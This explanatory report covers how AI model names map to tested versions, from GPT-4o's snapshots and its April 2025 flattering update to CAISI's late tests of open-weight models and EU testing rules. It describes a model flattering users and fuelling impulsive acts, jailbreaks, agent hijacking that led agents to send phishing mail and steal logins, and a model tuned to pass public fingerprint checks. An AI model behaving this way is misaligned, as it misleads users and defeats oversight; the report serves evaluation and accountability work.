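| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI begins withdrawing the update |
| August 2025 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restores it for paying users |
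| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for the first snapshot |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned shutdown of the second and third snapshots |

The second snapshot is dated 85 days after the first and two days before the report, so the first was no longer the newest version when the report came out. The report was still relevant because OpenAI kept offering the first snapshot to developers for another two years.

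### Which version did the report cover?

OpenAI does not name a dated snapshot anywhere in the report. The timing of the tests gives some clues.

| Tests | When | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities | During development, with a final round before launch | Probably the May snapshot and its precursors |
| Red teaming by more than 100 outsiders | Early March to late June 2024 | "Various snapshots" at different stages |
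| METR and Apollo Research | After the May release | Probably the May snapshot |
| Automated checks for harmful content | No date given | "Current GPT-4o" and "New GPT-4o" |

The findings on dangerous abilities therefore most likely apply to the May snapshot, but the report as a whole is not about a single version. It never clearly refers to the 6 August snapshot, the newest when the report came out. OpenAI may have tested that snapshot privately, but developers who adopted it had to assume that the earlier results carried over.

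The "New GPT-4o" in the last row was the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode, which OpenAI tested with both text and audio. On text, it did slightly better than the "current" model in one category of sexual content (0.98 against 0.95) and slightly worse on non-violent crime (0.97 against 0.99). These differences are small and could be chance, but the comparison shows that OpenAI itself had two models called GPT-4o. For part of its biological testing, it used a third version, a research model trained not to refuse dangerous questions. That is a sensible way to measure ability, but customers never had that version.

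### The flattering update

By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That is about one every ten weeks, only a little less often than Anthropic released new Opus models in 2026. OpenAI says it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", which apparently did not include these updates.

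OpenAI rolled out another update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

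Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a ChatGPT user could have talked to the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that people were now using "an earlier version", but did not identify it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

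OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI had postponed work on a closely related risk. In its August 2024 report, it described early users who spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it, and said it intended to study emotional reliance further, but gave no date. By April 2025 that research was under way, but OpenAI acknowledged that it was not yet part of its release process. The research came too late to help with the decision to release the update.

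OpenAI also admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes were not detailed enough. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, explain their known limitations, and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

### Why last week's finding might not hold

Suppose a researcher tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 17 April 2025 and found that it challenged a user's false belief in 90 of 100 conversations. A second researcher repeated the test on 26 April and got 60. The first result could have been wrong, the two researchers could have used slightly different methods, or OpenAI could have changed the model. Without a record of which version each had tested, they could not tell which explanation was right. A third researcher who got 90 again on 1 May might have wrongly concluded that the second had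 made a mistake.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, set out the general problem. They define a system's configuration as everything that could affect the behaviour under test, including the weights, system prompt, safety filters, settings, serving software and hardware. Let r be the process that connects a name, i, to a running configuration. The name is stable over a context C (a period, a country or a group of users, for example) if every request c in that context reaches the same configuration s:

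r(i; c) = s for all c in C

A safety claim is "bound" if the name it uses refers to the same system throughout the context in which people want to rely on the claim, and "unbound" otherwise. An unbound claim may still be true of the system someone tested, but nobody can use the name to find that system again.

The choice of context matters. A claim about GPT-4o in ChatGPT could have been bound for 20 April 2025 but unbound for the whole month. A claim about GPT-4o could also hold for the developer service and fail for ChatGPT. OpenAI describes the April update as a change to ChatGPT, so a researcher who had tested a dated snapshot through the developer service was probably unaffected. Ristea and Mavroudis set out to check whether dated names are that reliable.

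### 69,600 fingerprints

OpenAI's older developer interface returned a short code called a system fingerprint with each answer. OpenAI said the code identified the configuration that handled the request, and advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that something had changed. A snapshot that always ran on the same configuration should therefore have returned the same code every time.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected codes for six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 requests, from one account and one internet address, with the same settings each time. This gave them 11,600 codes per name, or 69,600 in all. Since they changed nothing on their side, any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

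| Name requested | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |

The most common fingerprint appeared on 10.2% of answers from the August 2024 snapshot, so the chance that two answers picked at random have the same fingerprint is at most 10.2%. A tester who compared the fingerprints of two answers from the same two months would therefore find a mismatch about nine times in ten, or more often, which makes the fingerprint close to useless for confirming that a model has stayed the same.

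It is much less clear that the models themselves changed. A fingerprint can differ because OpenAI moved a request to other hardware or updated its serving software, and OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint covers. Ristea and Mavroudis counted fingerprints but did not test whether the model's behaviour changed with them. They define a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations. The 129 fingerprints do not establish a material difference, though they do show that outsiders cannot use fingerprints to rule one out.

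The fingerprints do seem to carry some information about which snapshot was running. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot. The May and November snapshots shared no codes with each other or with any other name in the study. Someone with a large enough collection of old codes could perhaps have used them to tell the three snapshots apart. But OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint and left it out of its newer interface, so even this limited check is disappearing.

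### One name, several retirements

The shared name also made it hard to say when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, around GPT-5's launch, but brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had grown attached to the model's agreeable style.

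OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. For a service of ChatGPT's size, that could still be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI also said that business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

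For developers, the dates were different. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" on 17 February 2026. The dated snapshots and the alias "gpt-4o" stayed available, although VentureBeat had reported the removal as the end of developers' access to GPT-4o. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user's table from July 2026 lists the alias as another name for the August 2024 snapshot, even though the November one was newer.

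The same user complained that OpenAI's shutdown notices mixed up aliases and snapshots. In April 2026, for example, the company announced the end of "gpt-4-turbo", an alias, without mentioning the snapshot behind it. Developers had to guess whether OpenAI was removing the model or only one of its names.

The last two GPT-4o snapshots are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave notice on 14 October 2026, three months ahead instead of its stated minimum of six. Its table of shutdowns lists no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice. A user complained on the OpenAI Developer Forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". Evaluators who postpone testing an OpenAI model may therefore have less than six months to finish once its shutdown is announced.

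Even so, the August 2024 snapshot will have been available for 29 months, which is easily long enough for a test if the tester uses the dated name rather than "GPT-4o".

### What nine companies disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It defines a silent update as a change in a system or its behaviour that the company does not publicly link to a named version and a date. A new safety filter or system prompt can be a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same.

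The April 2025 update to GPT-4o seems to have qualified, at least at first. OpenAI later gave exact dates and a detailed explanation, but still did not give the new version its own name.

| What the company does | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Uses version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that customers can choose | 5 |
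| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders match a served model to its safety evaluation | 0 |

Abraham and Bucknall conclude that a lack of safety testing does not explain the missing link between test results and model versions, since most of the companies publish a good deal of testing. OpenAI's GPT-5 report, published a year after its GPT-4o report, gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers use names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not match the two sets of names, so readers still have to work out which snapshot OpenAI tested.

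Anthropic came closest. It said in its Claude Opus 4.7 report that it had run its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and the model's name refers to one fixed version. But for some dangerous abilities, it reported the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate risk, and arguably better than testing only the released model, but outsiders who test the released model should not expect to get the same score.

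The zero in the last row depends on a strict standard. Even if a company puts the right snapshot name in both its safety report and its answers to developers, customers have to trust that the name is accurate. Abraham and Bucknall found no company that offered a way to check. One of them did the scoring and the other audited the evidence. They looked only at public information, so a company could have good internal records and still score zero. But those records wouldn't help outsiders decide whether an old result still applies.

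Chatbots such as ChatGPT are even harder to track. Seven of the nine companies run a chatbot as well as a developer service, and none disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. Researchers who tried to find out by testing could also face legal trouble, because six of the nine had terms of service that banned benchmarking or restricted competing uses in ways that might cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest and rules on which changes should trigger a new test.

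### The same name, or the same model elsewhere

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" continuously available to developers from May 2024, but over nineteen months the name covered ten documented releases, about one every two months. An undated safety finding about "deepseek-chat" could refer to any of them.

DeepSeek recorded these updates in its public release notes, so a reader who knows the date of a test can look up which release was current. This is easy and works fairly well as long as testers report their dates and the company's notes are complete. But a late test of the alias would still examine the newest release, even if the developer had promised to test an older one.

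A model can also stay available after its maker retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its developer service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service, AWS Bedrock, listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired a version of its Command R model in September 2025, but Amazon's retirement date for it was 19 August 2026, eleven months later. Someone who checked only the makers' retirement pages would have thought that testing either model was moot while Amazon's customers could still use it.

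However, test results for the maker's version might not apply to Amazon's version. Other hosts can add their own filters, as Microsoft does by default for OpenAI's models. They can also store a model's parameters at lower precision (quantisation), which saves computing power but may change some answers. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model.

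### How to prove which model is running

The easiest improvement is for developers to include the full snapshot name and the test dates in every safety report. This would have answered most of the questions about the GPT-4o report. Readers would still have to trust the company, but three technical methods could reduce that need.

A content hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the code. A tester can record a model's hash at the time of the test, and anyone with a copy of the file can later recalculate the hash to check that the file is the same. Replicate, another of the hosts that Abraham and Bucknall studied, already identifies each version it serves by a hash and keeps old versions available.

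A customer using a hosted model does not have the file, so they have to trust that the host is running the one that matches the displayed hash. The hash also covers only the data used to calculate it. If the host hashes the weights but not the system prompt, it can change the prompt without changing the hash.

**Hardware attestation.** This method makes the computer that runs the model vouch for what it is running. As Ristea and Mavroudis describe it, the process would work roughly as follows:

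1. The company loads the model and its settings into a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment.
2. The hardware produces a signed report that identifies exactly what the company loaded, without revealing the weights.
3. The protected system signs each answer with a key tied to that report.
4. A tester saves the report on the day of the test, and anyone can compare it with the report for a later answer.

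If the reports match, the answer came from the configuration that the tester examined. The check works even if the company has tuned a new model to imitate the old one, because it does not compare the models' answers. It fails if the company controls the whole attestation system and can forge the reports. It also requires the company's cooperation, suitable hardware and a key-management system that AI companies do not yet have.

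Attestation could also be too sensitive. OpenAI's fingerprints changed often in two months, so reports that covered all the serving software and hardware might change constantly too. Someone would have to decide which changes required a new test. A related method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove a narrower claim, such as that it used a model with a particular hash, without disclosing the model. Researchers are still developing this method for AI.

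Outsiders can use **behavioural fingerprinting** to check whether a model has changed without the company's help. They send the model a fixed set of questions, store a statistical summary of its answers, and repeat the process later. A large enough difference suggests that the model has changed. One tool, LLMmap, can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. But detecting a small change in one model is harder than telling two different models apart.

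Asking more questions makes a change in the model more likely to be detected. If each question has an independent 1% chance of exposing a change, 100 questions will miss it about 37% of the time and 300 questions about 5% of the time. But a change that affects only requests about weapons could go undetected no matter how many questions are asked about other subjects, so matching fingerprints do not show that a model is still safe.

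A company that knows the questions could also train a new model to give the old answers. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some questions public, so others can repeat the check, and others secret, with regular replacements. If answers to the public questions stay the same while answers to the secret ones change, the company may have adapted its model to the public set. The secret questions would have to look like ordinary prompts, or the company could spot them.

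Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for regulators and behavioural fingerprinting for researchers who want a warning that a model may have changed. In April 2025, a ChatGPT user with access to attestation reports could have seen the report change when the update arrived and again when OpenAI edited the system prompt. After the rollback, a match with the original report would have confirmed which "earlier version" OpenAI had restored. Fingerprinting might have detected the update, since the change in tone was obvious, but it could not have proved that the restored model was identical to the old one. To learn before release that the new version was sycophantic, OpenAI would have needed a test for sycophancy, which neither method provides.

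## Open-weight models: no recall after a late test

OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o in about a day because it controlled the servers that ran ChatGPT. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option, so if a late safety test finds a problem, the developer cannot completely recall the model.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models after their release. It published its first results, on three DeepSeek models, one day after DeepSeek released a newer model. The results were still useful because many people kept running the older models.

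### Why nobody can call the weights back

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the open-weight model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Copies soon reappeared on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

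In a post quoted by Android Authority, the WizardLM team said it was completing the test quickly. It is unclear whether Microsoft ever published the result. OctoAI, a company that had started hosting the model, published its own toxicity results. Microsoft could hardly have acted much faster, but it still couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

Taking a model off the main sharing sites makes it harder for casual users to find. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined people can still get a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere, and that the developer cannot make users install a fix. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use and ban users.

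Many copies are also no longer the original model but derivatives, which people make by training a downloaded model further for their own purposes. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had more than 300,000 derivatives. In a report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba may have counted other sites or used a broader definition. Deleting the original Qwen models would not remove any of these derivatives, though most probably have few users, since about half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026).

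A recall would also need many independent hosts to cooperate. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines the hosts listed by AI Ping, a service that routes customers' requests to them. In the last quarter of 2025, 23 of the 29 hosts offered DeepSeek V3 or R1, and 23 offered V3.1.

### A file that anyone can check

An open-weight model cannot be recalled, but it is easier to identify than a hosted model that its developer could withdraw, because anyone who has downloaded the file can check its hash against the tester's.

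The hash does not show how a host runs the weights. Li and colleagues note that hosts may fine-tune them or add a watermark, and that the same model can differ between hosts in how much text it accepts and how it handles errors. They therefore treat each host's version as a separate service that can change over time.

CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights and running them itself. It tested a lower-precision version of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) warns that tests of hosted versions could give different results, especially for security and safeguards. The findings therefore apply most directly to people who run the model themselves.

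A hash mismatch shows only that the old test may not apply to a derivative. The extra training could have made the model safer or removed its refusals altogether, and someone would have to test it to find out.

### What CAISI tested, and when

None of the developers seems to have promised these evaluations. CAISI ran the first of them in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models.

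| Model | Released | CAISI's results | Delay | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 8 months | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 4 months | V3.1, August 2025 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 days | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Kimi K2.5, early 2026 |
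| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | A few weeks at most | Date unclear |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Dated 8 July 2026 | At least 22 days | Date unclear |

DeepSeek had therefore replaced all three models before CAISI published anything about them. It had also released a successor to V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp, on 29 September 2025 (Epoch AI, *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*; Malay Mail, 2025). CAISI's evaluation covered neither V3.1-Terminus nor V3.2-Exp.

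CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When tested with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the leading American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole their users' login details.

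The announcement was openly political and quoted the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A different jailbreak might also have produced a smaller gap, but 94% to 8% is hard to dismiss.

CAISI published much less about the safety of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI measured the model's abilities and political censorship but gave no jailbreak or hijacking results. The model solved 40% of one set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. It also had few users. A month after release, it had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, so a late warning would have protected fewer people.

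The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was also about ability and cost. CAISI estimated that the model was eight months behind the best American ones. V4 Pro solved 32% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI later tested V4's safeguards as a comparison in its assessment of GLM-5.2, which is dated ten weeks after the V4 evaluation. A reader who looked only for an evaluation of V4 would miss those results. Similarly, Google published its results for Gemini 2.0 Pro only in the model card for 2.5 Pro.

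GLM-5.2 got the fullest safety assessment after the first three DeepSeek models, with mixed results. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. It resisted hijacking well, and none of the publicly known attacks succeeded.

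CAISI described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals. Z.ai had published no results on safeguards, hijacking or hacking ability, so CAISI's late test may have been the first substantial public evidence on all three.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have published or revised it at least 31 days after the model's release. By then Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, which soon proved better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

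### How long old weights stay in use

The best evidence on DeepSeek comes from Li and colleagues, whose data begin the day after CAISI published its findings. From October to December 2025, DeepSeek V3 and R1 together received 32% of requests to the models they compared, more than any other entry, including the newer V3.2. The data come from a single service and do not separate R1 from V3, but they strongly suggest that CAISI's findings on R1 were relevant to many users eight months and several versions after R1's release.

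Li and colleagues suggest that a company that has tested a model in its product and adjusted its prompts to suit it may stay with that model rather than repeat the work for a newer one. They caution that their data do not show how quickly customers switch.

People also run old models on their own machines. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet every day for a year for computers running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models. They counted only computers that strangers could reach, usually because the owner had set them up carelessly. Meta had superseded Llama 3 in 2024, but they found it on 360 of the 362 days with data. Their totals work out to an average of about 1,400 computers a day with the default version of Llama 3, out of about 13,000.

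These figures count installed models, which may sit unused, on badly secured computers, which may not be typical. The count also relies on model names, and an alias such as "llama3:latest" could refer to different files. Most models did not last nearly as long, and half of the names appeared on 18 days or fewer. The models that persisted were mostly popular ones.

Downloads of older models also remain high. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report that Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both released in 2024, were downloaded more than 500 million times in 2025. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western model family, although Meta no longer updated or supported it. These totals greatly overstate the number of people using the models, because one user or automated system can download a model many times.

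The most extreme download figures are less relevant to safety. None of the 25 most downloaded models came from 2026, and 13 dated from 2022, according to a summary of Hugging Face's 2026 report (news.baeke.info, 2026). But the leading example, with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, is a small model that converts text into numbers, mainly for search, and can't write malware or answer questions about weapons.

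*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half of its peak, and its title suggests that lifespans are getting shorter, at least among scientists. But a model with a short lifespan can still keep a minority of its users for a long time. If a model peaks at a million users and falls to 400,000, a safety warning could still help those 400,000 people, even though the model's lifespan is over.

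### Who could act on a late result

A company using R1-0528 to handle its email could have responded to CAISI's hijacking results by requiring a person to approve the agent's messages before they were sent, or by switching models. Neither step required DeepSeek's help, and both would have been as useful on 30 September, after V3.2-Exp appeared, as before its release.

Hosts can protect many users at once by adding filters or dropping a model. Cloud companies that rent out computers also have some influence. Xu and colleagues found that ten of these companies accounted for nearly 47% of the exposed Ollama computers they observed, weighted by how long each computer stayed online. Those ten companies could pass a warning on to a large share of the owners.

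Owners who receive a warning may not act on it. Xu and colleagues also tracked five known security flaws in Ollama. For each flaw, at most 2.9% of the computers running a vulnerable version had installed a fixed one by the end of the study. Many others had gone offline. Updating Ollama is easier than replacing a model that a product depends on, so a safety report alone would probably change few of these installations.

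A late evaluation may be most useful to the developer of the next version. DeepSeek built V3.2-Exp on V3.1-Terminus and said the two performed about equally well, so a weakness in V3.1 could easily have carried over. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking suggests that a developer can make a model harder to hijack and still release its weights. There is no sign that CAISI's earlier report prompted Z.ai to do this, but the report clearly described the problem for any developer that wanted to fix it.

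Publishing a weakness can also help attackers choose a model. That risk was probably small for the DeepSeek results, because CAISI used a common jailbreak that attackers could already find.

### When a stronger open model is available

An old model may add little risk once a stronger one is free to download, because someone planning a cyberattack would normally prefer the better tool. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a test of building software attacks, and Kimi K3 scored 32%, so attackers had less reason to use GLM-5.2 after Moonshot released K3. Defenders who found out in August that GLM-5.2 would help with such attacks would not have learned much about the worst they could face.

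This is a good argument about people who are free to pick the most dangerous model. It is weaker if they can't afford the hardware the stronger model needs, and it does not apply to hijacking, where the victim still uses the old model for ordinary work.

The argument also assumes that someone has tested the stronger model. CAISI does not appear to have published a separate evaluation of V3.2-Exp or the full V3.2. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Debuts New AI Models to Rival Google and OpenAI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek released the full V3.2 on 1 December 2025. When CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking with other models eleven days later, the newest DeepSeek model in its table was still V3.1. CAISI's next evaluation of a DeepSeek model came in May 2026 and did not cover safeguards.

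For about nine months, the September report was CAISI's latest published evidence on how DeepSeek's models handled jailbreaks and hijacking. Its results for V3.1 were a useful warning about V3.2 if the newer model was just as easy to jailbreak, and if V3.2 was much safer, attackers had a reason to keep using V3.1. Without a test of V3.2, nobody could show that its release had made the V3.1 results irrelevant.

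When a test of the old model is nearly finished and no test of the new one is planned, dropping the old test leaves users of both models without test results.

### Fable 5: a hosted model withdrawn and restored

A developer that keeps a model's weights can set different safeguards for different users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against hacking. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted partners.

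Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite those safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using either model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

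| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government restricts access; Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. When the model came back, every customer got the new protection without installing anything.

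It is less clear that the withdrawal was justified. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It later reported that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases, so the episode affected more than one model.

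The shutdown of Fable 5 reached every user at once, unlike a drug recall. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, those users could have got the same help from other models, though the company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The government could have ordered American companies to switch off their models too, but it could not have switched off copies of an open-weight model already on people's computers, however serious the finding.

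### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights came out

The main alternative to a late test is to test an open-weight model before publishing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. TechInformed covered the results after Moonshot had released the weights.

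This order of release lets the developer change its mind. While K3 was only a hosted model, Moonshot could have added filters, limited access or kept the weights private. If a test had produced the same findings a week later, after the weights were out, Moonshot could no longer have imposed filters or access limits on everyone using the model.

According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The best models did so in 20 tasks on average. K3 got further in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, reaching step 17 on average and completing the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

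The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access to their networks. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers used a simulated network with no active defenders, so real attacks would probably be harder.

It is unclear whether Moonshot considered these results before it released the weights. Four days is enough time to postpone a release, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again. Moonshot had also announced its deadline before the assessment came out. A developer that wanted the results to affect the release could have waited for them before setting a date.

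The assessment was also limited to hacking, and K3's hosting setup restricted which tests the two agencies could run. AISI said it intended to test K3 again once the weights were public, but gave no date. That second test could be more thorough, but it would come too late to affect the release.

A test before release should also account for what people will do with the weights afterwards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in refusals intact. Good refusals can be a reason to release a hosted model, because the developer controls them and can repair them. But before releasing an open-weight model, the developer needs to know what it can do once someone has removed its refusals.

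## European and Californian rules on which version must be tested

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made most of their promises about safety reports voluntarily. The European Union and California now require such reports by law at or close to release, so less safety work is left unfinished when a model is replaced. Deciding which later changes to a model require a new report is harder, and under both laws the developer makes that decision first.

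### What the EU counts as a new model

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since 2 August 2025. Its safety-testing duties cover only models "with systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a model's recall, or fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

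Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main round of training on a huge amount of data. Anything the developer does to the model after that, before or after release, is part of the same model's life. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that later work by the original developer is "never a new model". The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

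A version number therefore has no legal effect. Google's four Flash models of 2026 are versions of one model if Google built them on one pre-training run, and separate models if it repeated the pre-training each time. Outsiders can rarely tell which is true, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states that GPT-5.5 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. The summary is dated 29 July 2026, 96 days after the model's release and four days before the Commission could impose fines.

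Developers cannot avoid testing by calling a new version the same model, because they must assess a model's risks throughout its life.

The Commission uses a different rule when someone else modifies the model. The modifier takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For an original trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the cutoff is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ for a modifier who knows the figure, 50 times higher than for one who doesn't.

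The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, in ways its original developer could not foresee. It concedes that few current modifications reach the threshold. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions that quickly and materially changed a model's abilities by fine-tuning it with far less than a third of the original computation. Someone who trains a downloaded model to stop refusing requests would normally fall far below the threshold, as would the makers of most Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face.

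### When a developer must update its report

The Act states its safety duties in general terms. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed steps for meeting them. Developers can sign the Code or show another way that they comply with the Act.

A developer that signs the Code must fully assess a model before releasing it. By release day, it must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report, but not the assessment, can be up to 15 business days late if the developer has already sent an interim report justifying the release and the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith.

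Even this short delay can last longer than a model remains the newest version. If Google had used the whole delay for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released on 13 August 2026, the full report would have been due on 3 September, the day after 3.8 Flash came out.

After release, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation per answer and a serious incident. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. For other causes, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them.

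Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with three exemptions:

- The model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
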